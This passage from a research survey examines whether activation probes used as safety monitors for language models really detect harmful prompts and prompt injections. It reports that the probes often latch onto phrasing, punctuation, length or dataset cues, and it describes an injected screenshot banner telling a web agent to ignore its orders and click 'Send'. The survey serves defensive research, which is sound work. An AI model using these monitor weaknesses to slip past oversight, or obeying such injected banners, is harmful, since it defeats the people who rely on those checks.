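| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The Llama probe did barely better on OR-Bench than the text-only classifier, which scored 0.640. Each probe flagged dangerous-sounding harmless prompts far more often than ordinary ones. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt looks.

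When Alpaca prompts replaced OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998 on the same toxic prompts. The probes would have seemed excellent if they had been tested only on that comparison. Alpaca's prompts are on safer subjects than OR-Bench's and also come from a different source, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference raised the scores.

Thresholds transferred from XSTest to OR-Bench even less well than rankings did. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because the toxic prompts scored lower. Some of this may be due to style, since people wrote XSTest's prompts by hand and a language model generated OR-Bench's. Language models also labelled OR-Bench's prompts, so some of the apparent errors may be disputable cases. But OR-Bench estimates that fewer than 2% of its safe prompts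 are really toxic, and if that is right, mislabelling is unlikely to explain false-positive rates of 29% to 42%.

Tsatsos mainly asked whether an auditor can keep using a probe after the developer replaces the model. Tsatsos moved each probe unchanged from a base model to two successors, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The mean-difference direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the transferred probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027 and usually rose. If the rotation alone weakened the probe, and both classes of prompt formed equally round clouds, d-prime would shrink in proportion to the cosine of the angle. In the distilled models, that would leave 82% to 86% of the original d-prime, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

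Directions unrelated to safety, including one for whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. Two harm directions can therefore point different ways and still rank prompts almost equally well. The probes also had the same weaknesses on the distilled models, where they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

### The same comparison in ten languages

Easy negatives can also hide differences between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that a harm direction separates harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in languages with little training data as in English, even though models refuse harmful requests in those languages much less often. They concluded that the models still represent harm in those languages but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, objected that the harmless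 prompts in that experiment were too easy.

Balani and Panda ran two comparisons, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy one used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and the hard one used XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts. (They mistakenly describe the unsafe prompts as safe requests in their paper, but they count them as harmful.) Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy comparison and 0.534 on the hard one. They translated all the prompts into nine languages with a machine translation model, trained logistic-regression probes on the English activations, and applied the probes unchanged to the translations.

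| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
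| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On easy negatives, every language scored above 0.91. On hard negatives, Telugu and Swahili fell to about 0.8, and Amharic was close to chance.

Balani and Panda checked whether poor translation could explain the drop in AUROC by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but on Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. General translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Telugu. Some XSTest prompts may still have lost their benign meaning, because a pun on "kill" may become a literal killing in another language and still return to English as "kill".

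The drop may also come from how the model splits text into tokens. For each English word, Qwen needs about eight tokens for the Telugu equivalent and about one for the Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word and translation quality, the amount of training data available in a language no longer significantly predicted the drop. Hindi doesn't fit the token explanation well, since it needs about as many tokens as Amharic on Qwen but its drop was only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these possible causes.

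A more basic limitation is that the easy and hard conditions used different probes, each trained on its own English prompts and read at the layer where it worked best in English (layers 13 and 23 in Qwen). The fall in AUROC could therefore reflect a weaker representation of harm, a probe that transfers less well, or a layer that transfers less well. Applying the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca to the translated XSTest prompts, at the same layer, would be a more direct test. The experiment shows that good transfer on easy negatives doesn't guarantee good transfer on look-alikes, but it doesn't establish that these models represent harm poorly in Amharic.

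Balani and Panda's English result, 0.997, is also far above Tsatsos's 0.878 to 0.931, although both used XSTest. Tsatsos kept whole types of prompt out of training, whereas Balani and Panda describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which would let a probe train on several prompts about killing things and then be tested on another. Unlike Tsatsos, they also formatted the prompts as chats. Llorente-Saguer found that chat formatting raised the average true-positive rate of last-token probes from 69% to 91% at 1% false positives. XSTest scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the data was split and how the prompts were formatted.

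### Look-alikes that share a topic

The two prompts in an XSTest pair often differ in subject, so a probe could separate them by subject alone. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, prevented this by building 450 pairs in which both requests are about the same dangerous topic but only one asks for harmful help.

Schwarz withholds the harmful requests, so the pair described here is invented. The harmful request might ask for a text message about an unpaid parcel fee that gets people to enter their card details on a copied payment page. The harmless request, called the twin, might ask which phrases in such a message would push people to enter their details, so that support staff can warn them. Both requests are about the same fraud and mention card details and a copied page.

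Language models drafted the requests to Schwarz's specification. A request counted as harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone did not make a request harmful, nor did harmful material that the user wanted to analyse, translate or moderate. Requests in the harmless half had to ask for legitimate work such as research, prevention or moderation. Schwarz marked a request as uncertain if the action, its target or its likely effect was unclear.

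Schwarz reviewed every candidate by hand and did not use probe scores to decide which pairs to keep. The main set has 70 pairs, seven in each of ten categories. For this set, Schwarz reviewed 140 candidates blind and accepted 132. A fixed rule then picked one for each position. Three further sets, of 43, 120 and 217 pairs, supplied secondary tests.

One person labelled the pairs, and Schwarz checked the labels with an OpenAI model, which matched the human label on 94% of the 900 individual requests. When shown both requests in a pair, the model classified them as having the same topic 93% of the time but the same form of request only 72% of the time, so the pairs control topic better than phrasing. Removing the pairs with contradictory labels changed no AUROC by more than 0.023, so disputed labels don't explain the main result.

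The probe was a mean-difference direction fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz set each model's threshold so that about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench prompts scored above it. At these fixed thresholds, the probe caught 94% to 98% of 320 further AdvBench prompts. Its AUROC for separating AdvBench from Alpaca was 0.996 to 0.999.

On the 70 main pairs, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The fixed threshold still caught most of the harmful requests, but it also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless twins. On XSTest's safe prompts the same probes raised almost no false alarms. (Balani and Panda quote a fall to 0.590–0.690, which comes from an earlier version of Schwarz's paper and a different set of pairs.)

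Results on the secondary sets depended heavily on the model. On the set of 120 pairs, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 harmful requests and 119 of their benign twins, so the threshold barely separated them. The probe for Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 107 harmful requests and 61 benign twins.

Both halves of a pair probably score above the threshold because they share a dangerous topic. Length may also contribute, because Schwarz's probe uses the largest value of each entry across the prompt, which extra words can raise but not lower. Requests in the main set are 20 to 38 words long, while XSTest's are mostly short questions.

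Another probe that Schwarz tested had high false-positive rates on both sets. It read activations while the model wrote its reply and compared them with stored examples of dangerous and harmless categories. In three models, it flagged 46% to 74% of the main set's twins and 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe's errors on XSTest therefore depend on what kind of probe it is, and a low false-positive rate there doesn't predict a low rate on same-topic requests.

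### Ranking a pair and setting a threshold

Despite these false alarms, Schwarz's probes scored the harmful request above its benign twin in 83% of the main pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% for Mistral 7B and 93% for the other three models. This measure, called pair ranking, compares each harmful request only with its own twin. The AUROC on the same data compares each harmful request with every twin in the set, so it is sometimes called a pooled AUROC.

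A probe can rank every pair correctly and still have a much lower AUROC. Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 6 and 3, and their benign twins score 8, 5 and 2. Each harmful request scores higher than its own twin, so the pair ranking is 100%. AUROC compares every harmful request with every twin. The harmful request scoring 6 is below one twin and the one scoring 3 is below two, so 6 of the 9 comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 0.67. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags at least two of the twins.

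More generally, suppose each score is the sum of a part that both halves share, such as the effect of the topic, and a part that belongs to one request:

harmful score = *t* + *δ* + *e*₁

twin's score = *t* + *e*₂

Here *δ* is the average effect of harm. Let *t* vary between pairs with standard deviation *σₜ*, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ vary independently with standard deviation *σₑ*. If all of these are normally distributed, then

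pair ranking = Φ(*δ* / √(2*σₑ*²))

AUROC = Φ(*δ* / √(2(*σₜ*² + *σₑ*²)))

The shared part cancels within a pair, so *σₜ* appears only in the formula for the AUROC. With *δ* = 1.5, *σₑ* = 1 and *σₜ* = 2, the probe scores the harmful request above its twin in 86% of pairs, but the AUROC is 0.68. A threshold that catches 95% of the harmful requests also flags 83% of the twins. These invented values give results similar to those of Schwarz's weaker probes.

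Schwarz also compared each harmful request with the benign twin from another pair in the same category. Pair-ranking accuracy fell in all five models, from 83% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 88% in Qwen 2.5 32B, though the Qwen 2.5 32B drop was at the edge of statistical significance. Matching requests only by broad category therefore leaves variation that the probe picks up, and much of that variation comes from the particular subject or wording of each request.

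In the terms used for brain responses, the direction has some sensitivity to harm when topic is held fixed, but low specificity, because many other things also change the score. A deployed monitor can't use pair ranking because it receives one request at a time, without its twin, and has to compare each score with a common threshold.

A badly placed threshold could have been the only problem, so Schwarz tried choosing a new one with pair-grouped cross-validation. This divides the pairs into five groups and keeps both halves of a pair together, so that no topic is used both to set the threshold and to test it. Four groups supply the threshold that minimises

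balanced error = ½ × (share of harmful requests missed + share of twins flagged)

and the fifth group tests it. Flagging everything would give a balanced error of 50%, as would flagging nothing. The mean-difference direction still made substantial errors. The threshold had been badly placed for these pairs, but the scores of harmful and harmless requests also overlap too much for any single threshold to work well.

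The models themselves can usually tell the requests apart. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in 295 of 302 trials (98%). The direction ranked 132 of the 151 pairs correctly (87%) and had an AUROC of 0.824. The AUROC should not be expected to match the model's 98%, because comparing two requests side by side is easier than judging one alone. But the direction also ranked the same pairs less accurately than the model did, which suggests that it misses information the model can use.

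When Schwarz put a space between all the letters, the model still chose correctly in 98% of trials, but the direction's AUROC fell to 0.732. Of the 135 harmful requests that originally scored above a threshold and that the model judged correctly in both versions, 50 scored at or below it with the spaces added. Spacing the letters also makes a prompt much longer, and the probe reads only the first 64 tokens, so cutting off the end of the request may explain part of the fall.

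### What better training recovers

The mean-difference direction is a very simple probe, and other methods do better. The next table gives Schwarz's results on the 70 main pairs for several probes that saw no pairs in training, and includes word counts for comparison. All thresholds were set on other prompts and left unchanged.

| Method | Training prompts | AUROC | Pair ranking | Harmful requests caught | Twins flagged |
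| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 | 83–93% | most | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.799–0.893 | 94–97% | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Whitened mean difference | 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 | 100% | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Local covariance | 43 categories | 0.943–0.964 | 97–99% | 87–94% | 13–16% |
| Word counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535 | 59% | 73% | 66% |

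Logistic regression ranked the pairs better than the mean difference did, but at its fixed threshold it mostly replaced false alarms with misses. Even with a threshold chosen on other pairs, its balanced error was 16% to 30%. More flexible classifiers trained on the same prompts did no better overall.

The whitened mean difference is the most promising reply to Schwarz's main result. It replaces the mean difference with

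*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻)

where *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ are the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the classes differ by 2 along a topic direction with a variance of 4, and by 1 along an unrelated harm direction with a variance of 0.25. The mean difference weights topic twice as heavily as harm. Dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 0.5 and 4, so harm now counts eight times as much as topic.

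Schwarz fitted this probe in three models to about 3,000 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories. The probe ranked all 70 pairs correctly. At its fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged 11 to 18 of the 70 benign twins, far fewer than the plain mean difference did. The local covariance probe, which estimates the variation separately around each new request, wrongly flagged 9 to 11.

These probes also used different training prompts, chat formatting and a different way of combining tokens, so the covariance correction may not explain all of their improvement over the simple direction. Schwarz picked them for the threshold test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well, which could make the results look better than they would on new data. On the set of 217 pairs, the whitened probe flagged only 5% to 7% of the twins but missed 15% to 19% of the harmful requests. The local covariance probe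 missed 30% to 44%. Although the probes do much better than the simple direction, they still make many errors for a monitor whose traffic would be mostly harmless.

Within Schwarz's data, classifiers trained on the pairs themselves separate the harmful and benign halves with few errors. In three models, logistic regression and two more flexible classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with balanced errors of 4% to 11%. They reached 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs without further training. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two halves of a pair, but a direction fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca captures little of it.

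However, that information may be differences in vocabulary rather than an understanding of harm. A classifier trained on the same pairs using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.955. Schwarz also found that, in three models, predicting from activations gave no measurable improvement over predicting from the text alone. The halves of a pair probably differ consistently in vocabulary, since a request for prevention or moderation work is likely to mention staff, reviews or warnings more often than a request to commit the crime. All four sets came from the same kind of process and the same reviewer, so these differences could help a classifier on the secondary sets too.

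A word-count classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of 0.976 on data like its training data but only 0.535 on the main pairs. A version that used strings of characters scored 0.567 on the pairs. Mean-difference directions learned from the activations on the same two collections reached 0.701 to 0.860. They therefore captured some transferable signal that word counts missed, although it was too weak to support a usable threshold.

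Harmful inputs and their benign look-alikes always differ somewhat in wording, so a probe's success in telling them apart is more convincing when a text classifier trained on the same examples fails. The text classifier scored well below the probes on Tsatsos's held-out XSTest groups, but not on Schwarz's pairs after the classifier and the probes had both trained on those pairs.

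## Controls for wording, format and dataset

A benign look-alike controls only for the cues its maker thought of. Schwarz's same-topic pairs, for instance, still differed in vocabulary. Harmful prompts from one collection may also share a sentence pattern, a typical length or a final punctuation mark, and a probe can learn any of these.

### Keeping the form and removing the harm

One control keeps the form of a harmful prompt but replaces its content, so that "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite four collections of harmful prompts this way, preserving grammar and length. They trained probes on three chat models, using one of the harmful collections and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca or Dolly instruction datasets. The probes correctly classified at least 98.6% of the original test prompts,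 but only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones.

The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe flagged 92% of requests like the one about bread. One caption in the paper describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as high, which is inconsistent with the paper's argument. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of the meaning of harmfulness.

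The probes clearly relied on phrasing. It is harder to tell whether they also responded to harm, because Wang and colleagues reworded only the cleaned prompts. A probe that classified every reworded prompt as harmless would have scored 100%. Rewording harmful requests in the same way would provide the missing comparison.

The results also do not show that the models fail to represent the difference between harmful inputs and benign look-alikes. Suppose a model represents form and harm along two perpendicular directions. A typical AdvBench prompt has activation (3, 2), with 3 units of form and 2 of harm, and a typical Alpaca prompt has (0, 0). The mean-difference direction is then (3, 2), and the threshold halfway between the two groups is a dot product of 6.5 with that direction.

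| Prompt | Activation | Score | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, original form | (3, 2) | 13 | yes |
| Harmless, original form | (3, 0) | 9 | yes |
| Harmless, reworded | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| Harmful, reworded | (0, 2) | 4 | no |

The first three rows reproduce the published pattern, although this imaginary model represents harm perfectly. Every training prompt with that form was harmful, so training did not penalize the probe for relying on form.

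A direct test would add cleaned prompts, labelled harmless, to the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did something similar for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts that were formatted like injections. After Kale and Vishwanath added such texts to the training data, the probes flagged 3–16% of them, across six models. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. The activations already contained usable information for telling injections from harmless look-alikes, but the probes had not learned to use it from the original training data.

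The same extra data improved a filter that read only the text, so the information may have been in the wording. A retrained classifier may also learn patterns specific to the new examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports such a case with text-based detectors. Training on 419 benign prompts with security-related language helped on prompts from the same curated source but not on 872 benign prompts from elsewhere, regardless of how many of the 419 were used.

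Wang and colleagues asked the three models whether the original harmful prompts and ordinary instructions were malicious, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers did not ask about the cleaned prompts. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful and cleaned prompts overlapped. Such a plot keeps only the directions in which activations vary most, and harm may lie along a direction with less variation.

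### Asking what activations add to the text

Another way to check for surface cues is to train a classifier on the text alone. When Wang and colleagues tried this with counts of words and short phrases, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word patterns on toxicity and jailbreak detection. Results like these show that a test set is easy, but a probe with a similar score may rely on something other than those words.

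The comparison is fair only if both classifiers learn from the same prompts, as Tsatsos's did. In place of activations, the word-based version of that text classifier received a list of word weights, which in their basic form are

weight = (times the word occurs in the prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

The logarithm makes common words count for little. Tsatsos also tried adjacent word pairs and prompt length alone, and compared the probes with whichever version did best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule, under which a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the following margin is positive:

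margin = best probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

The baselines include always guessing the commoner label, and a text classifier that can also use features such as length, digits and capital letters.

A probe's margin over a word classifier depends partly on choices unrelated to the model. If only the best layer is reported, the margin may be inflated, because with dozens of layers one will do well on the test data by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data. The number of labelled examples matters too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe that scored 0.90 would appear to add 0.064 to the 500-label classifier's score and nothing to the 5,000-label classifier's.

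A word-based baseline can also miss cues that separate the classes, such as text length. Kale and Vishwanath reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for injection probes using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. A probe could therefore beat a word counter on that test just by detecting length.

Some probes outperform text classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a classifier based on word statistics on synthetic conversations, and the word classifier did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. In *Why2Speak*, probes that predicted whether a model would intervene outperformed a text classifier only modestly before the model reasoned about its decision, and by much more afterwards. But the text classifier saw only the prompt, and one that also read the model's written reasoning might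 have matched the probes.

A positive margin rules out the cues that the baseline could use and no others.

### The full stop at the end of a prompt

Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation because, by his account, AdvBench prompts always end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. But AdvBench prompts may be the ones that more often lack it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, prints its example instructions without a final full stop, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that 84% of its harmful instructions end in a word, compared with 19% of its harmless ones.

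Either way, a probe can exploit it. Take the rule "flag any prompt that ends in a word", which with those figures has a true-positive rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 19%. A rule with only two possible scores produces many ties, and each tie counts as half a win, so

AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.84 − 0.19) / 2 = 0.825

The harmful and benign instructions often end in different characters, so a classifier that used only the last character would seem fairly good at detecting harm. Partly for this reason, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does not compare the refusal direction with its harm direction, which is read at the last token of the instruction.

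Probes that read a single token near the end of a prompt are especially vulnerable to changes in punctuation. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far such changes rotate the activation at the end of a user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9° on average, and replacing it with a slash by 26.4°. For comparison, the average angle between two different prompts was 34.6°.

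They also tested how much such changes affect detection, using a probe for malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections. They added about three small typing errors to each message, such as a wrong full stop or a neighbouring key. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. This is a test of invariance, because the errors rarely changed what the user was asking for. A second model compared replies to clean and misspelled prompts, including much more heavily misspelled ones, and classified the intent as preserved in 94.6% of cases.

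Stripping punctuation removes one cue that someone noticed. A dataset contains many others, and splitting it randomly into training and test prompts leaves all of them in both sets.

### Holding out whole datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing controls for dataset-specific cues that nobody has noticed. The researcher trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. A cue found only in the test dataset can't help the probe, because the probe never saw it in training.

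In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary text. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognizing one of those eleven was enough to know the label. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those from ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts both come from all the datasets.

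| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Holding out one dataset can hide a probe's failure to generalize if a similar dataset stays in the training data. Fomin's Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts when he held out AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench prompts when he held out HarmBench, or 71% across the two. When he held out both together, it caught 45%, evidently because training on one had helped it with the other.

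David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. A linear probe that reads one token had an AUROC of 0.998 under cross-validation, but 0.814 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. The best of the five probes, which weighs information from the whole message, had an AUROC of 0.918 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. The paper's summary compares the 0.998 with the 0.918, although they come from different probes. The 0.814 and 0.918 are averages over only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain a single class and AUROC needs both. On the same seven, the linear probe detected 39% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 97% under cross-validation.

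A probe may perform worse on a new dataset because it has lost a cue that worked only on its training data, because the dataset contains a kind of attack it never learned to recognise, or because its scores have shifted as a whole. At the default threshold, all five of David and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one benign dataset of multi-step conversations about using software tools, but a higher threshold might have worked.

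Wang and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and Alpaca, then tested it on AdvBench, where accuracy ranged from 0.4% to 43%. The lowest figures came from probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, whose harmful prompts are questions. AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions, so these probes may have learned to flag questions. But accuracy near zero shows only that nearly all the AdvBench prompts scored below the threshold. The ranking of harmful prompts above benign ones may have transferred better, as it did when Llorente-Saguer applied directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca to HarmBench.

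Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions most useful for this lowered attack-detection accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the dataset therefore seems to overlap with information about the attack, so removing the first may also remove some of the second. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tried gained 0.7 points.

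Leave-one-dataset-out testing can't show that a probe relies on a cue the datasets share. If alarming words are common in every harmful dataset and absent from every benign one, a probe that detects only those words will pass. Fomin warns that the test is too lenient when datasets were built by similar methods. The test works best combined with benign look-alikes from a source the probe has never seen.

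### Adding something harmless but equally noticeable

When an attack is added to an otherwise normal input, a probe may respond to the presence of the addition and not to its meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. They took screenshots from 80 recorded tasks and added banners with malicious instructions. One banner told the agent to ignore its orders and click "Send". They trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and tested the probe on 20 of the tasks.

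The probe separated screens with malicious banners from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. As a control, Li and colleagues added harmless banners, such as cookie notices and sale announcements, in similar positions. The probe separated these screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance, so it appeared to have learned to recognise malicious content.

Li and colleagues warn against that reading because the harmless banners differed from the attacks in text density and in how much they sounded like instructions. The banners also differed in colour and length. The researchers then made three closer controls that matched the attack's position and colour. One contained the attack's characters in scrambled order, another contained a harmless command of similar length, and the third contained no text.

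| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of attack against this banner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded as strongly to scrambled text as to an attack. It scored the attack above the harmless command in 18 of the 20 tasks, so it may have picked up some meaning. But there were only five different harmless commands, and the scrambled text kept the attack's capitals and punctuation, which could be cues. As with the cleaned prompts, the probe's training data contained no harmless banners, so we can infer little from the result about what the model could distinguish.

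A second comparison used injections hidden in a page's code or in a tool's output. The probe scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000. This length difference is zero for every clean input by construction, so the perfect score results from a flaw in the test set and does not show that the classifier is a usable detector. When Li and colleagues compared these injections with harmless insertions of roughly equal length, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.36, meaning that it usually ranked the harmless text higher.

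### Control tasks with random labels

An older worry is that a probe may learn a task by itself, with little help from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. They then defined

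selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point gain on the real task could have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity here is a property of a probe on a task, unlike the selectivity index of a single neuron.

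Critics doubt that the control task measures only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table with no learned parameters can solve the task by storing the label of each word in the training data, which makes the task trivial in a way that real language isn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. It should have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of ELMo's layers relies on control accuracy also depending on the model's representations. Probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate but more selective than probes on the first, and Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are harder to identify from the second layer.

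For whole prompts, Barez and colleagues describe a version of the method that assigns random labels to inputs instead of word types. Memorised labels can help a probe when words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, but new prompts don't recur, so a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on them however much it can memorise. When Li and colleagues shuffled their training labels, the probe fitted the shuffled labels perfectly (training AUROC 1.000) and scored 0.492 on the real test labels.

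Training a probe on random labels can reveal leaks between training and test data, but it can't detect reliance on a surface cue. If only one class of inputs ended in a full stop, a probe that used nothing else would predict the real labels well and fail to predict random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

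## Separating harm from the model's plan to refuse

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a signal of the coming refusal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as a signal of harm would. Matching the prompts more closely can't solve this problem, because the model would probably still refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one even if the two differed only in harm.

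Researchers compute harm and refusal directions in the same way. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) defines its refusal direction as the mean difference between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. Other researchers would call that a harm direction.

The model's mistakes can show whether a feature tracks harm or the model's plan to refuse. A harm signal should be high on a harmful request that the model answers and low on a harmless request that it refuses, and a refusal signal should do the opposite. A monitor that relies on the refusal signal will therefore miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer and flag harmless ones that it is about to refuse.

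### Reading two different tokens

Zhao and colleagues studied such mistakes in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the last token of the user's instruction (the instruction token) with the last formatting token before the reply (the template token). The formatting tokens seemed important for refusal. Without them, refusals of AdvBench prompts fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and by 15 to 17 percentage points in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

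At each position and layer, they averaged the activations on harmful prompts that the model refused (*μ*⁺) and on harmless prompts that it answered (*μ*⁻). They then gave every other prompt, with activation *h*, the score

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*⁺) − cos(*h*, *μ*⁻)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

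At the instruction token, harmful prompts that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless prompts that it refused mostly had negative ones. The pattern reversed at the template token. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models encode harmfulness at the instruction token and refusal at the template token.

The harmful prompts are weaker evidence than the refused harmless ones. Models answer few AdvBench prompts, so for the instruction token the researchers also used prompts that the models accepted only after the formatting tokens were removed. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this step on 18 models and found that removing the formatting mostly made the replies incoherent. In Llama 3 8B, the number of "accepted" harmful prompts rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model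 really complied with fell from 88% to 10%. The model would have refused most of those 226 prompts in normal use. The formatting tokens come after the instruction token, so removing them can't change its activation. These prompts would therefore resemble refused harmful prompts even if that activation reflected only the plan to refuse. The refused harmless prompts don't have this problem, because incoherent replies don't create false refusals.

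### A question that reverses the expected answer

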